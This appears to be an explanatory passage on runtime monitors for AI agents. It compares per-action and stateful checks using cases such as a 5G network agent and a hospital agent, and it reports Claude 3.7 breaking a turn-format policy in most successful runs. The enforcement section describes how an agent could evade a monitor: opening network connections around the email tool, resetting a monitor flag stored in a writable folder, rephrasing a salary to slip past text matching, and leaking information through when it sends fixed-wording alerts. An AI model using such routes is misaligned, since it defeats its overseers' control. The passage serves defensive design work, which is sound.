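Lotfi, Shanto and colleagues argue in *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) that checks on single actions miss the most important violations. They describe cases that involve no attacker. In one, an agent managing a 5G phone network repeatedly lowers the priority of the capacity reserved for emergency services. Each change passes its own check, but together they make the reserved capacity miss its mandated recovery time. In another, a hospital agent speeds up several discharges that are each justified but together violate the required observation period.

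The paper sets out a vision and reports no experiment, but it is easy to prove that a guard needs memory to enforce some constraints. Xiao and colleagues constructed four forbidden runs in which every call also occurs in some permitted run. In one, the agent makes more than the two transfers it is allowed. A guard that checks each call without remembering earlier ones must approve either all such transfers or none. ContrAgent caught all four violations because it keeps a count or a state, as Schneider's machine does.

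Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge that some guards have a memory, but object that people write the rules for these guards by hand and that each guard covers only one agent. ContrAgent partly avoids the first problem, because a language model drafts its rules from policy documents and people review them. Controllers like Minsky and Ungureanu's can share information between agents. But the 5G example also involves a deadline. Once the network has missed the recovery time, refusing the next change is useless. The monitor would have to refuse an earlier change, while there was still time to restore the capacity, so it would need a model of the network, as a shield does.

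A monitor that takes its rules directly from written policies can also interrupt successful runs. Xiao and colleagues checked recorded customer-service runs against policies that forbid an agent to write to the user and call a tool in the same turn. Claude 3.7 broke this rule in 97% to 99% of the runs that achieved the right outcome. A monitor that strictly enforced the rule would have interrupted nearly all of those runs.

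### What enforcement requires

Every relevant action has to pass through the monitor. An assistant that can run its own programs may be able to open a network connection without using the email tool, so the office must close that route or monitor it too. The assistant must also be unable to alter the monitor. If the monitor stores its flag in a folder the assistant can write to, the assistant can reset the flag to 0.

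Schneider and a colleague built prototypes that insert the security automaton into a program's code, with a check before each relevant instruction. They protected the added variables from the rest of the program. This method could work for the hand-written script, but a neural network's weights contain no instructions to put checks before, so the network's check belongs in the software that carries out its tool calls. A check there works for all four assistants.

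The labels must also be correct. If a salary reaches the assistant in a search result that isn't labelled as a private read, the flag stays at 0 and the monitor approves every later send. ContrAgent's defence against hostile instructions recognises untrusted values by matching text, so it can miss a value that the model has rewritten. Similarly, a monitor that searched outgoing emails for "£52,000" would miss "fifty-two thousand pounds".

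The agent also needs a permitted action at every point. Suppose the office adds a rule that after any private read, the assistant's next action must be to report the read to an outside auditor, which counts as a send. After a private read, the message rule forbids the report, while the new rule forbids everything else. ContrAgent checks each rule separately, so it would allow the read and then reject whatever the assistant tried. Its search for conflicts between rules wouldn't find the problem, because an assistant that never reads a private file can obey both. Agent-C can't express "next" in its rules, but if the new rule instead required the report at some later point, Agent-C's solver would find no permitted continuation and refuse the read.

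Agent-C checks that a permitted continuation exists, but not that the assistant can bring it about. For example, a run might be able to continue only if a manager approves a request, and the manager may not respond. A shield would include that lack of response among the environment's possible moves.

Halting an agent can cause the harm that the rule is meant to prevent, so it is not always a safe fallback. Wang and colleagues describe a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Suppose the robot puts a pot on the stove and goes to the front door to fetch a parcel. After nine minutes, the monitor predicts a violation and halts the robot at the door. The stove stays on, and a minute later the robot has broken the rule. If nobody else is at home, the pot boils dry. Sending the robot back to the kitchen, switching the stove off remotely or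 calling a person would each have been better.

Blocking a single action can do harm too. Suppose the office assistant opens the salary file and notices that it is in a folder clients can read. It tries to email the person who manages the folder, but the monitor blocks the email because the assistant has just read a private file, so the salaries stay exposed. The office could let the assistant send an alert with fixed wording, such as "Please check who can open this folder". Even this could leak a little information, since an assistant could send the alert only when a particular salary is above £50,000.
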